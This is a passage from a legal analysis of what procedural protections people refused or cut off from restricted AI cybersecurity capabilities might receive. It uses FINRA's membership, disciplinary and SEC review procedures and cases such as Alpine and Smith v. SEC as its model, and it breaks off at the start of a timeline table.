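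An applicant with no entitlement to access might instead claim that the refusal deprived them of liberty. The Court in *Roth* accepted that a refusal could affect liberty if the government made a charge that damaged the person's standing in the community, or imposed a stigma that closed off other jobs. The university had done neither when it declined to rehire Roth, and a bare refusal of AI access would do neither as well. An applicant would have a stronger claim if the licensing body recorded them as a suspected criminal and shared the record with every AI company, and the companies then shut them out. A body that gives no reasons and tells nobody else is therefore safer from this claim than one that explains its refusals publicly.

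The freedom to follow an occupation is also a form of liberty. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Supreme Court held that New York could not keep a man out of the legal profession on character grounds without letting him confront his accusers. Because Willner was an applicant, not a practising New York lawyer, the case is probably the best precedent for a refused applicant. But without admission he could not work as a lawyer in New York at all. In FINRA's order 26-13, Craig quoted a Second Circuit decision that due process protects the choice of occupation only against a complete prohibition, and he thought that even a bar from FINRA firms would leave Stanley some work in the securities industry. Similarly, a penetration tester without the strongest model can still test systems. If clients increasingly insisted on tests that only a restricted model could do, the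 tester's argument would get stronger.

These constitutional protections would not help foreign applicants who live abroad, because the Supreme Court has said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. If an applicant shows a loss of liberty or property, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due.

### What a federal licensing agency would owe

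If Congress gave licensing to a federal agency, applicants would get some basic procedural protections without having to win the argument about entitlement. These would come from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work.

Section 555(e) requires an agency to give prompt notice when it denies a written application made in connection with an agency proceeding. The notice must include a brief statement of the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. This would be an improvement for someone like the security researcher in OpenAI's forum. But "brief" can mean a sentence or two, and the section doesn't require the agency to disclose its evidence.

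Section 558(c) covers licences, which the Act defines broadly enough to include almost any form of official permission. When someone applies for a licence required by law, the agency must decide within a reasonable time, but it needs to hold a formal hearing only if another statute requires one. Existing licence holders get considerably more protection. Before the agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It may skip this if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that thought a user was building a cyberweapon could easily rely on that exception. If a holder applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the old one stays in force until the agency decides.

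| | Refused applicant | Holder facing revocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due process, if the Constitution applies | Usually nothing without an entitlement, a stigma or exclusion from an occupation | Notice and some kind of hearing, if the rules limit the reasons for revocation |
| Administrative Procedure Act, if a federal agency decides | A decision within a reasonable time, prompt notice and brief grounds | Written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, except for wilfulness or public safety |

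Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's refusal as arbitrary, although judges tend to defer on national security. The Act covers only authorities of the US government. In the FINRA model, it covers the SEC but not FINRA itself, so a private licensing body could refuse people without giving grounds unless another law required them. For an ordinary first-time applicant, the choice between a public and a private body matters more because of the Act than because of the Constitution. Congress can write similar duties into the law that sets up a private body. It has partly done so for FINRA, which the Securities Exchange Act requires to provide a fair procedure.

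## What procedure does FINRA owe the people it refuses or disciplines?

Congress has given brokers by statute much of the procedural protection that the courts have declined to find in the Constitution. FINRA can register as a national securities association only if the SEC determines that its rules meet the conditions in section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registered securities associations*). One condition, section 15A(b)(8), requires the rules to "provide a fair procedure" when FINRA disciplines a member firm or its staff, denies a firm membership, bars a person from working for a member, or limits any person's "access to services offered by the association or a member thereof".

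The words about access to services nearly describe a restricted AI capability. If OpenAI belonged to a licensing body with the same statute, its Cyber models would be a service offered by a member. If the body barred a penetration tester from using them, it would be prohibiting that person's access, even if the tester didn't belong to the body or work for a member. The service can be modest. In *Mr. Durham's Brief in Support of Application for Review* (2024), Mark Durham asked the SEC to review FINRA's refusal to let him use its arbitration forum, where he hoped to get an entry removed from his regulatory record.

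### The duties in section 15A(h)

Section 15A(h) sets out what a fair procedure must include. In disciplinary cases, paragraph (h)(1) requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the person of them, give the person a chance to defend against them, and keep a record. If FINRA imposes a sanction, it must state what the person did, which provision the conduct violated, and why it chose the sanction.

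Paragraph (h)(2) covers denial of membership, bars on joining a member firm, and limits on access to services. FINRA must notify the person of the specific grounds "under consideration", let the person be heard on them, and keep a record. If it then refuses, it must state the specific grounds.

For an AI refusal, (h)(2) is the closer model, because a refusal need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. FINRA might refuse a brokerage because it has too little capital or an inexperienced supervisor, and it has to predict how the firm would behave as a member. Similarly, the security researcher on OpenAI's forum faced no charge to defend against. A licensing body that had to follow (h)(1) would need to find a violation before refusing anyone, which might tempt it to make accusations it couldn't support. Paragraph (h)(1) better fits a revocation in which the body accuses a user of attacking somebody's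 network.

The words "under consideration" require FINRA to tell the applicant about its doubts while it is still deciding. A letter explaining a refusal after the fact would meet the duty to state grounds but not the duty to give notice before the decision. None of the AI companies' programmes promises such advance notice, though Anthropic's requests for more information might sometimes have the same effect.

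Paragraph (h)(2) sets no deadline and does not require FINRA to disclose its evidence or offer an internal appeal. It also does not specify who decides, who bears the burden of proof, or whether an applicant can be heard in person or only in writing. FINRA fills these gaps with its own SEC-approved rules. If Congress copied only (h)(2) into an AI statute, applicants would get considerably less procedural protection than FINRA's applicants do.

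Paragraph (h)(3) lets FINRA act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards in a few urgent cases. For example, it can suspend a member in such financial trouble that it cannot safely continue in business. It can also cut off a non-member's access to FINRA's own services if the non-member does not meet the requirements and cannot safely "continue to have such access". The word "continue" limits that power to people who already have access. A drafter adapting this paragraph for AI would have to extend it to services offered by members, because the dangerous capability belongs to the AI company.

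A hearing helps a refused applicant much more when the applicant can argue from a clear standard. Section 15A(b)(3) requires FINRA to admit any registered broker or dealer, subject to the grounds for refusal in section 15A(g). Those grounds include failing to meet FINRA's standards of finance, operations, training or competence, and past misconduct that the firm is reasonably likely to repeat. OpenAI, by contrast, considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, and an applicant would find it very hard to prove at a hearing that OpenAI had judged this wrongly.

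### How a disciplinary case proceeds

FINRA's Department of Enforcement investigates before it charges anyone. FINRA now offers a firm an introductory meeting when its case reaches Enforcement, updates the firm at least every 90 days, and shares the findings and related evidence before proposing formal action, as Eckert and Paredes describe in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026). Anyone likely to be charged usually also receives a Wells notice, a letter inviting them to argue against the charges in advance. They now generally have 30 days to reply.

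Eckert, a law professor, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, reviewed FINRA's enforcement programme at its request and want FINRA to go further. Their proposals, as listed by the law firm Akerman, include written notice when a case reaches Enforcement, naming the assigned staff and the potential violations, and access to transcripts and exhibits. Eckert and Paredes relied on dozens of meetings and their own judgement and did not analyse past cases, so their report is better evidence of what firms and their lawyers find unfair than of how often FINRA charges the wrong people.

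Enforcement can file a complaint only if a separate office inside FINRA authorises it under Rule 9211. Rule 9212 requires the complaint to describe the conduct in reasonable detail and identify the provision it allegedly violated. The respondent has 25 days to answer under Rule 9215. If the respondent ignores both the complaint and a second notice, the hearing officer can treat the allegations as admitted and decide the case by default.

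Rule 9251 gives the respondent access to the investigation file, which Enforcement must normally start making available within 21 days of the answer. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-23* (2018) explains that Enforcement can withhold some documents, including those that are privileged, those that would reveal examination or investigative information, and those that federal law forbids it to disclose. But it cannot use these exceptions to withhold material evidence that favours the respondent.

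One of FINRA's hearing officers and two panellists from the industry usually hear the case. Enforcement must prove that its allegations are more likely true than not. Under Rule 9268 the hearing officer normally has 60 days from the deadline for the final briefs to write the decision, which must include findings of fact and reasons for any sanction.

Either side can appeal to the NAC, FINRA's internal appeal body, within 25 days under Rule 9311. An appeal usually stays the sanction, so a broker facing a bar can keep working, but it does not stay a permanent cease-and-desist order. Under a FINRA rule change that the SEC published as a proposal in 2020 and later approved, a hearing officer can restrict a respondent's activities during the appeal. The NAC can increase a sanction as well as reduce it.

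Firms that lose before the NAC now have more time before the worst sanctions take effect. The D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel Alpine before a full SEC review. About six months later, in June 2025, FINRA began delaying expulsions until the SEC finishes its review or the deadline to request one passes, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*. A July 2025 change also lets FINRA give people a short time to ask the SEC for a stay before an immediate sanction begins, as PolicyRisk's *FINRA gives brokers a fighting chance against instant bans* reports.

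### How FINRA handles a membership application

A firm that applies to join FINRA must prove that it meets all 14 admission standards in FINRA's *1014. Department Decision*. The standards cover things like capital, supervision, record-keeping and staff training. If the firm meets them, FINRA's staff must grant the application. They can't refuse it because they think the market already has enough brokers.

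The thirteenth standard is the most relevant to AI. It requires that FINRA have no information indicating that the applicant "may circumvent, evade, or otherwise avoid compliance" with the law or FINRA's rules. This is a prediction about future misconduct, like the one an AI company makes about a stranger who wants help writing exploits. Some events in an applicant's past, such as a settled SEC case or a pending criminal charge, create a presumption that the staff should refuse, which the applicant can overcome by showing that it meets every standard. If an applicant falls short, the staff can still approve it with restrictions that address a specific concern. A licensing body could similarly approve some uses of a model but not others.

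Under FINRA's *1013. New Member Application and Interview*, the staff have 30 days to reject an application that is not substantially complete, giving reasons, or to ask for more information. The applicant has 60 days to answer the first request and 30 for later ones. The staff must then interview the applicant, with at least seven days' notice. Lawyers and consultants can attend, according to FINRA's *The Membership Interview*.

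At the interview, FINRA's staff must go through the admission standards with the applicant and hand over any information from other sources that they intend to rely on. If they find such information later, they must send it promptly with an explanation. People applying for access to dangerous AI capabilities would benefit a lot from this rule, because many mistakes about a person start with information from someone else, such as a former client with a grudge, and applicants can't correct information they never see.

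The staff must issue a written decision within 30 days of the interview or of receiving the last documents, whichever is later. A refusal must explain the reasons in detail and cite the standards the applicant failed. If 180 days pass without a decision, the applicant can ask FINRA's Board to order one. The Board must respond within seven days, but it can give the staff up to 90 more days for good cause. The applicant doesn't get automatic approval when FINRA misses a deadline.

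A refused applicant has 25 days to ask for a review under FINRA's *1015. Review by National Adjudicatory Council*, and must explain specifically why the decision was wrong. Within ten days, the staff must provide an index and copies of the documents they considered, except those the applicant submitted. If the applicant wants a hearing, a subcommittee of at least two people holds one within 45 days. Both sides can bring lawyers and witnesses, and a court reporter transcribes the hearing. The subcommittee recommends a decision within 60 days of the hearing, and the full Council then affirms, changes or reverses the refusal, or sends the case back. The Board can also choose to review the case itself.

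A refusal normally stays in force while it is under review. According to FINRA's *Membership Decision*, even asking the SEC for review does not suspend it unless the SEC orders otherwise.

In its 2018 notice, FINRA acknowledged that the 45-day limit for hearings was difficult to meet and that most hearings took place well after it. It proposed 90 days instead, but the limit is still 45. The Board has since approved a first set of changes to the membership rules, and as of October 2026 FINRA planned to file them with the SEC by the end of the year.

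### A refusal that the NAC reversed

In June 2026 the NAC overturned a refusal in FINRA's *In the Matter of the Request for Review Filed by Firm A* (2026). Firm A, which the published decision does not name, was a small brokerage and an existing member. It needed approval because its foreign parent's ultimate owner was merging with another foreign company. FINRA staff forbade Firm A to carry out any part of the ownership change while they considered the application, but Firm A was not a party to the merger and could not stop it. The merger closed in March 2025, and Firm A learned of the closing from a press release.

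In April the staff told Firm A that the closing had broken the restriction and raised serious doubts under the thirteenth standard, and asked it to explain. Firm A replied in May, and the staff refused the application on 18 June. The firm therefore knew the main objection and had answered it before the refusal, as (h)(2) envisages. The staff took the answer as a failure to accept responsibility.

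Firm A did better before other decision-makers. At the hearing, the staff's witnesses agreed that the merger was their only evidence that the firm's owners disregarded FINRA's rules. The NAC found that the closing of a foreign merger in which the firm played no part did not show that the firm might evade the rules. It did not need to decide whether Firm A had broken the restriction.

The staff had also relied on a settlement in which Firm A paid the SEC $400,000 because its employees had used unapproved messaging. The settlement created a presumption of refusal. But in March 2025 the same department had told the SEC that Firm A could remain a member, citing the steps the firm had taken to fix the problem. The NAC considered those findings strong evidence for the firm and held that it had overcome the presumption.

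The duty to give reasons affected the result. The staff testified that they had not finally decided whether Firm A met the other standards. But the written decision gave no other grounds for refusal, so the NAC reversed it and told the staff to grant the application, leaving them to decide only about restrictions and a membership agreement. If the staff had been free to add new objections after losing on the old ones, the appeal would have been worth much less. Similarly, in *Domestic Securities* (1996), the SEC set aside the NASD's refusal to loosen restrictions on a firm's trading because the NASD had not explained the basis for its decision, according to BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Rejects Appeal By Failed Buyer of FINRA Broker Dealer*, whose author represented the firm.

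Firm A waited almost a year from the refusal to the reversal, and 20 months from its application. It had agreed to extend the deadlines for the staff's decision, the hearing and the recommended decision. An applicant has good reason to agree to such requests, since it wants the people deciding its case to think well of it. Firm A could also tolerate the delay because it remained a member throughout. A new firm could not have opened for business during those 20 months.

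### People with disqualifying records

Some past events, including certain criminal convictions and wilful violations of securities law, trigger a "statutory disqualification" under the Exchange Act. Under the Rule 9520 series, a disqualified firm, or a firm that wants to employ a disqualified person, can ask for an exception. The applicant must show that the membership or employment would be consistent with the public interest and investor protection. Firm A went through this process after its SEC settlement, and the staff approved its application with a plan of extra supervision. If a case goes to a hearing, the panel makes a recommendation to FINRA's Statutory Disqualification Committee, which makes its own recommendation to the NAC.

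Only a member firm can start this process, by applying as the individual's sponsor. If no firm will sponsor someone with an old conviction, that person never gets a hearing. A similar rule for AI might help a tester with a juvenile hacking conviction who now works for a respected company, but it would not help an independent researcher with the same record.

| | Discipline | Membership application | Eligibility despite a disqualification |
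| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden of proof | FINRA's Enforcement department | Applicant, with a presumption of refusal after some past events | Applicant firm |
| Disclosure | Most of the investigation file, starting within 21 days of the answer | Outside information at the interview; the documents considered within 10 days of a request for review | Relevant documents and exhibits before a hearing |
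| Who decides | Three-member panel, then the NAC | Staff, then the NAC | Staff can approve; otherwise the NAC, after a panel and a committee make recommendations |
| Time limits | 25 days to answer; decision within 60 days of the final briefs; 25 days to appeal | 180 days for a decision; 25 days to seek review; hearing within 45 days; recommendation within 60 more | No overall limit |
| Access in the meantime | Usually continues during the NAC appeal, and expulsion also waits for any SEC review | A new applicant stays out; an existing member can keep operating, sometimes with restrictions | An existing member usually stays in; a newcomer has to wait |

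### How often FINRA refuses applicants

FINRA publishes much more data on discipline than on refusals. FINRA's *Key Statistics* shows that in 2024 it filed 730 new disciplinary actions, barred 182 individuals and expelled four firms. The count of actions includes settlements and minor violations. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts differently, found 552 actions in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). *Key Statistics* has no figures for membership applications, refusals, withdrawals or appeals.

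According to the 2018 notice, FINRA received 125 applications from new firms in 2017 and 340 from existing members that wanted to change their ownership, control or business. It took an average of 120 days to process a new firm's application and 63 days to process an existing member's. In 2025, 98 firms joined FINRA and 163 left, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Neither source has enough data to calculate a refusal rate, because the 2017 figures don't include outcomes and the 2025 figures don't include applications.

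A refusal rate on its own could also mislead. In the notice, FINRA proposed to clarify that an application produces no final decision if the applicant withdraws it or lets it lapse, or if FINRA rejects it as incomplete. The applicant then has no decision to appeal to the NAC. An applicant that expects the staff to refuse has a reason to withdraw, because an adverse licensing decision can create a presumption against it the next time it applies. FINRA could therefore turn away many firms while formally refusing very few. A licensing body for AI would need to publish its withdrawals and lapsed applications alongside its refusals, or outsiders could not tell whether appeals were available to the people who needed them.

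### What an AI applicant would receive

Suppose a freelance penetration tester applies to a licensing body for help with exploit development, and the body suspects that her client reference is forged. Under a statute copied from (h)(2), the body would have to tell her, before deciding, something like "the client named in your reference has not confirmed that you worked there". Telling her that her "account is ineligible", or listing everything the body generally considers, would not be enough.

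She would then get a chance to be heard, perhaps by sending the contract or asking the client to call. Paragraph (h)(2) doesn't clearly entitle her to a live hearing, and a written reply would probably be enough for a factual dispute this simple. The body would have to keep a record, which should include the reference, the client's answer, her reply and any automated score that influenced the decision. Without it, a reviewer could not tell whether the body had considered her reply.

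If the licensing body still refused the applicant, it would have to state the specific grounds, for example that she had not shown a lawful purpose because the client denied hiring her. FINRA's rules would give her more than the statute does, including the client's message, a named standard, a deadline and an appeal to people who had not made the first decision. She would not have access to the capability during the appeal.

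A user accused of misuse would receive the protections in (h)(1), including specific charges and a chance to defend against them. If the body thought an attack was under way, a rule adapted from (h)(3) would let it cut the user off immediately and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

### Where the analogy between brokers and AI users fails

FINRA knows far more about its applicants than an AI licensing body may know about its own. Under the Exchange Act, FINRA can admit only firms already registered as brokers or dealers, and the application includes a business plan, financial statements and staff fingerprints. FINRA can also check brokers' histories in the Central Registration Depository. An AI licensing body may have only a name, a passport photo and a short description of a project. If the name is false, the notice giving the grounds for refusal goes to an impostor, who can use it to prepare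 a better application under another name. Fair procedure therefore depends on a reliable identity check, and at OpenAI many of the complaints arise at that step.

A licensing body could also have far more applicants than FINRA. If it received 10,000 applications a year, that would be 80 times as many as FINRA received from new firms in 2017. It might still be able to interview everyone, which would take about 45 full-time staff at one day per applicant. But if only a tenth of the applicants appealed, it would have to hold 1,000 hearings a year with lawyers, witnesses and transcripts. A procedure designed for about a hundred firms a year would have to become much simpler, or most applicants would wait too long for their right to it to be of much use.

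FINRA's applicants can also bear costs that many AI users can't. FINRA found that for new firms that went through a full review, application fees made up about 20 percent of the cost of applying, while outside help and internal work each made up about 35 percent. A company may accept those costs to enter the brokerage business, but an independent researcher who wants to use a model to check a suspected flaw probably won't.

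Brokers also stand to lose more than testers do, because a brokerage generally cannot deal with the public in the United States without joining FINRA, while a tester can keep working without a restricted model. This weakens the case for a full hearing after every AI refusal, though less so for a small security firm whose competitors all have the model.

Many AI applicants will live abroad. Paragraph (h)(2) protects "a person" and does not mention nationality. If Congress reused that wording, foreign applicants might gain statutory rights they lack under the Constitution. Congress might not want to extend those rights to someone it suspects of working for a hostile government. The licensing body might also be unable to check a foreign employer's letter or a foreign criminal record, and it would have to decide whether to hold gaps in the evidence against applicants who did not cause them. FINRA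 puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If an AI body did the same, an honest researcher in a country with poor records would often lose.

FINRA has more chances to correct a wrong approval than an AI licensing body would. It can inspect a member's books, demand testimony and impose sanctions for years after admission. An AI company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, and a licensing body could require it to share the usage logs. But an approved user can copy a working exploit in a minute and keep it after losing access.

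Finally, section 15A(b)(8) applies only to limits imposed "by the association". FINRA does not require brokerages to hire everyone it clears, and a licensing body might likewise leave AI companies free to choose their customers. OpenAI could then refuse the model to a tester who had won her appeal. To prevent that, the statute would have to require the companies to serve licensed users, or at least to give notice and reasons when they refuse someone.

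## What do the SEC and the courts add, and how long does it take?

A penetration tester who lost her appeal inside a licensing body built like FINRA would next appeal to a government agency, and then to a federal court. For FINRA's refusals, that agency is the SEC, and its review is the first time anyone in government has to look at the decision. The SEC can order FINRA to let an applicant in. But a case can take years, and an applicant who never had access has to go without it in the meantime.

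### How a refusal reaches the SEC

Section 19(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to promptly notify the SEC of decisions for which it owes a fair procedure, from final disciplinary sanctions to limits on access to services. The person affected then has 30 days to apply for review, or longer if the SEC allows it. The SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. An agency supervising AI licensing could use a similar power to help applicants who can't afford an appeal, for example by reviewing one refusal that raises the same problem as hundreds of others.

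Applying for review doesn't suspend FINRA's decision unless the SEC orders a stay, which it can do on written statements alone. But when people FINRA has punished appeal to the SEC, FINRA's own rules automatically suspend any sanction except a bar or an expulsion, according to *Brief in Opposition*, which McConnell, Johnson and colleagues submitted to the Supreme Court on FINRA's behalf in 2025.

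A stay does almost nothing for a refused applicant. It keeps things as they were before the decision, so a suspended broker can go back to work, but an applicant still has no membership. To help her, the SEC would have to order FINRA to admit her provisionally. A similar order for a dangerous AI capability would give the applicant the capability before anyone had found that the licensing body was wrong to refuse it. Refused applicants therefore depend on a quick final decision more than people appealing a revocation do.

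Section 19(d) also doesn't reach everyone who lacks access. In *Nasdaq Stock Market v. SEC* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that it can't be used to challenge the fees that stock exchanges charge everybody for market data, because those fees came from general rules. An independent researcher who can't get Daybreak Red because OpenAI doesn't accept individuals would probably face the same obstacle if a licensing body adopted that rule. The researcher could ask the supervising agency to change the rule, as section 19(c) lets the SEC do with FINRA's, but that can be slow. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) describes a financial services company that petitioned the SEC in 2021 to change three FINRA arbitration rules. The SEC declined, and in July 2026 the court held that it had not adequately explained its refusal and told it to reconsider.

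### What the SEC checks

The SEC applies section 19(e) to disciplinary sanctions and section 19(f) to refusals of membership, bars on working for a member, and limits on access.

| | Section 19(e): sanctions | Section 19(f): refusals and limits on access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Did the person do what FINRA found? | Do the specific grounds for the refusal exist in fact? |
| Rules | Did that conduct violate the provisions FINRA named? | Did the refusal follow FINRA's rules? |
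| Purposes | Are those provisions consistent with the Act's purposes, and did FINRA apply them that way? | The same, for FINRA's rules |
| If the answers favour FINRA | The SEC affirms or reduces the sanction, or sends the case back | The SEC dismisses the appeal |
| If they don't | The SEC sets the sanction aside and can send the case back | The SEC sets the refusal aside and orders FINRA to grant admission or access |
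| Other grounds for relief | The sanction is excessive or oppressive, or burdens competition unnecessarily | The refusal burdens competition unnecessarily |

Suppose an AI licensing body refuses the tester because a client has denied hiring her. A reviewer applying section 19(f) would check whether the client said this and whether it was true. If the client had confused her with another contractor, the ground for refusal would not exist in fact and she would win. Section 19(f) works less well if the body refuses her because it predicts that she will misuse the model, since a prediction cannot be verified in the same way. The reviewer can still check the facts behind the prediction and whether the body's rules allowed it to draw that conclusion from them.

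The SEC has to make these findings itself. Its review of the facts is close to de novo (deciding afresh, without deferring to the first decision), although it can rely entirely on the record that FINRA compiled. But under section 19(f), the SEC can't overrule FINRA simply because it would have taken a more lenient view of the risk. If FINRA's grounds are true, its rules are sound and it applied them properly, the SEC must dismiss the appeal unless the refusal burdens competition unnecessarily.

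Section 19(f) has no equivalent of the "excessive or oppressive" test. A suspended broker can use that test to argue that two years should have been six months, but a refused applicant can't use it to argue that FINRA should have admitted her with restrictions. She would have to point to a FINRA rule that requires it to consider restrictions. An AI statute should include the test, because a body worried about exploit development might still safely allow someone to get help with malware analysis.

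The remedy in section 19(f) is also rather limited for dangerous capabilities. Section 19(e) expressly lets the SEC send a disciplinary case back to FINRA, whereas section 19(f) requires it to dismiss the appeal or order access. The body might refuse the tester over her client reference, then learn that she has been selling exploits to a criminal group. If the reference turned out to be genuine, a reviewer following section 19(f) literally would still have to order access. Letting the reviewer send the case back when serious new evidence appears would fix this, but the body could then add new objections after losing on its old ones, which FINRA's staff could not do to Firm A.

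Applicants sometimes win. In 1987 the SEC set aside the New York Stock Exchange's refusal to let two of its members, William Higgins and Michael Robbins, install telephones on the trading floor to talk to outside customers, because the exchange had not justified the restriction. The case is closer to an AI refusal than most membership disputes are, because the two men wanted a tool rather than entry to a profession. But they were already members, and the exchange knew them. The firm that won *Domestic Securities* in 1996 was also already a member. A first-time applicant whom the licensing body doesn't know has a somewhat harder case.

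Even if the tester wins, she might not get access to the model. An order under section 19(f) is directed to FINRA, not to the member that offers the service, so under a licensing law with the same wording, OpenAI could still refuse her.

### Going to court after the SEC

Someone who loses before the SEC can ask a federal court of appeals to review its order. The court decides legal questions afresh, but it must accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could find sufficient. The SEC is therefore the last place where the tester can realistically prove that her client made a mistake.

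The court also can't normally consider an objection that the person didn't first make to the SEC. In *Eric S. Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw), Smith lost a potentially strong constitutional argument this way. He was the majority owner of a company whose subsidiary was a FINRA brokerage, but he never registered with FINRA himself. FINRA found that he had defrauded four investors of $130,000, ordered him to repay it, and barred him from associating with any FINRA member. The SEC affirmed this in August 2024, less than two months after the Supreme Court decided *Jarkesy*, a case on the right to a jury. Smith didn't mention that decision to the SEC.

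He raised it for the first time in court, and in March 2026 the Sixth Circuit held in *Smith v. SEC* that he was too late. Smith argued that raising it earlier would have been futile because the SEC had always rejected such claims. The judges replied that futility depends on what an agency has the power to do, not on what it is likely to do. The SEC could have cancelled the sanctions and then sued Smith in a court where he could ask for a jury. He also argued that *Jarkesy* had changed the law, but the judges thought the decision had only applied an older case, and in any event he could have asked the SEC for permission to file another brief.

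Two of the three judges added that Smith might well have been entitled to a jury if he had raised the claim in time. Judge Rachel Bloomekatz agreed that he had lost his claim, but objected to her colleagues spending many pages on a question they could not decide. She was right that their discussion of it is not binding. The court issued an amended opinion in June with the same result, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). That month, the investor Mark Cuban and several legal groups urged the court to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026) reported.

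Under a similar statute, an applicant refused access to an AI capability would have to raise every argument with the agency, including ones the agency has repeatedly rejected. A security company's lawyers would know this, but an independent researcher filling in the agency's appeal form probably wouldn't, and could lose the right to make a constitutional argument before knowing the argument existed. The agency could prevent some of these losses by printing a warning on the form.

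### Alpine and the private nondelegation doctrine

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise regulatory power only under adequate government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme because the boards of coal producers only proposed prices and a government commission made the final decision.

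FINRA's defenders rely heavily on *Sunshine*. In Smith's case, FINRA described itself as a subordinate "aid" to the SEC, and Smith dropped his nondelegation claim in response. But this description weakened FINRA's position on the jury question. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that if FINRA merely helps the SEC, then the SEC imposes the punishment, as it did in *Jarkesy*. A licensing body that described itself this way would run the same risk.

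The main decision on FINRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024). FINRA began a disciplinary case against Alpine, a brokerage, in 2019. According to McConnell and colleagues, FINRA alleged that Alpine had taken more than $54.5 million from its customers by charging excessive fees and seizing their securities. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the misconduct. Alpine's appeal to the NAC suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop.

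FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times. It started a second, expedited case, in which a single hearing officer could expel the firm. Alpine could have appealed directly to the SEC, but the expulsion would have taken effect at once, and Alpine would have had to ask the SEC for a stay. Since Alpine can't legally operate as a brokerage without belonging to FINRA, it could have gone out of business before the SEC considered whether FINRA was right.

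Alpine sued, and an emergency order stopped the hearing in 2023. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA could not put an expulsion from the expedited case into effect until the SEC had fully reviewed it or the time to ask for review had run out. The majority thought the chance to request a stay was probably not enough supervision. According to Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review*, the majority treated immediate expulsion differently from other sanctions because it forces a firm to close its securities business, and later review can't reverse that.

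The majority let FINRA continue the hearing itself. It also thought FINRA probably doesn't violate the doctrine when it enforces its own private rules and seeks remedies that go only to FINRA. It didn't decide whether the Constitution required the government to appoint FINRA's hearing officers. The whole ruling was preliminary and based on a limited record, so it is only a prediction of how Alpine's claim would turn out.

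Judge Walker would have stopped the entire expedited case. He thought the majority focused too narrowly on the moment of expulsion, and that the timing of supervision mattered as much as its amount. FINRA investigates, prosecutes and judges people before the SEC is involved, and a later reversal doesn't undo the investigation or the hearing. His point has some force for a firm that spends years and a lot of money defending itself. But if the government had to supervise every step, it would lose much of the benefit of using a private body, because officials would need enough staff and expertise to do the work themselves.

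In March 2025 the NAC ordered Alpine's expulsion in the original case and suspended the order so that the SEC could review it first. That June the Supreme Court declined to review the D.C. Circuit's decision, and FINRA began delaying expulsions generally. The Court's refusal doesn't mean it agreed with the D.C. Circuit majority.

### Does *Alpine* help someone who was never admitted?

If a statute forbids AI companies to give anyone a capability without a licence, a refusal shuts the applicant out just as an expulsion does. A private body makes the decision, and it takes effect immediately, before any government official has reviewed it. Unlike Alpine, the applicant couldn't regain her position through a stay. The argument that government must review the decision before it takes effect therefore seems at least as strong for her as it was for Alpine.

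The argument about harm is much weaker, because Alpine had an existing business that might have closed for good, while most applicants would only be delayed in starting something new. The remedy is also harder to apply. Postponing an expulsion lets a firm remain a member, but postponing a refusal either changes nothing or gives the applicant access. A court would be very reluctant to hold that the Constitution requires a licensing body to give a possible attacker a dangerous tool while an agency reviews the case. *Alpine* is more useful to an applicant as an argument for fast agency review than for access in the meantime.

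The exception would be people who already use a capability when the law first requires a licence. A small security firm might have built its whole business around a model and then have to apply for permission to keep using it. The licensing body would count this as a new application, but the firm would have as much to lose as Alpine did. Except in emergencies, the statute should treat such firms as existing holders until their cases are decided.

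Judge Eric Murphy's separate opinion in *Smith* further examines the difference between refusing a person and punishing one. Early stockbrokers could trade in coffee houses or on the street without joining an exchange. Since 1983 Congress has generally required brokers to join a private association, whose procedures lack some of the Constitution's protections. Murphy asked whether Congress can make people give up those protections to work. If nobody has a right to run a brokerage until Congress permits it, Congress can perhaps attach almost any condition to its permission. Murphy doubted this, because the same logic would let Congress force arbitration on everyone who has a job. He suggested starting from the old common-law freedom to work in any lawful trade. This would undercut the argument that brokers waive due process when they register, but he left the question open.

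The AI case is somewhat different, because nobody has a common-law right to use OpenAI's model, and OpenAI can keep it private. But if OpenAI and the tester are willing to make a sale, a law that forbids it without a private body's approval takes away a freedom both had. Murphy's question would then apply to the tester too, though less strongly than to a broker, since she can still test systems without that model.

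*Alpine* also creates a problem for revocations. If a licensing body had to wait for full agency review before cutting off a user, someone it suspected of an attack might keep the capability for months. The firm in that case remained a member throughout and apparently continued its misconduct despite an order to stop. An AI company can enforce a restriction technically, by switching off the risky functions, but switching off all of them is much like an expulsion. It would be better for an official at the supervising agency to confirm emergency suspensions very quickly. This would involve the government from the start, though the confirmation would probably count as state action, so due process would apply.

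### Frank Black's decade

The case of Frank Black, a broker since 1971, shows how long the whole process can take. The dates below come from the *Memorandum and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
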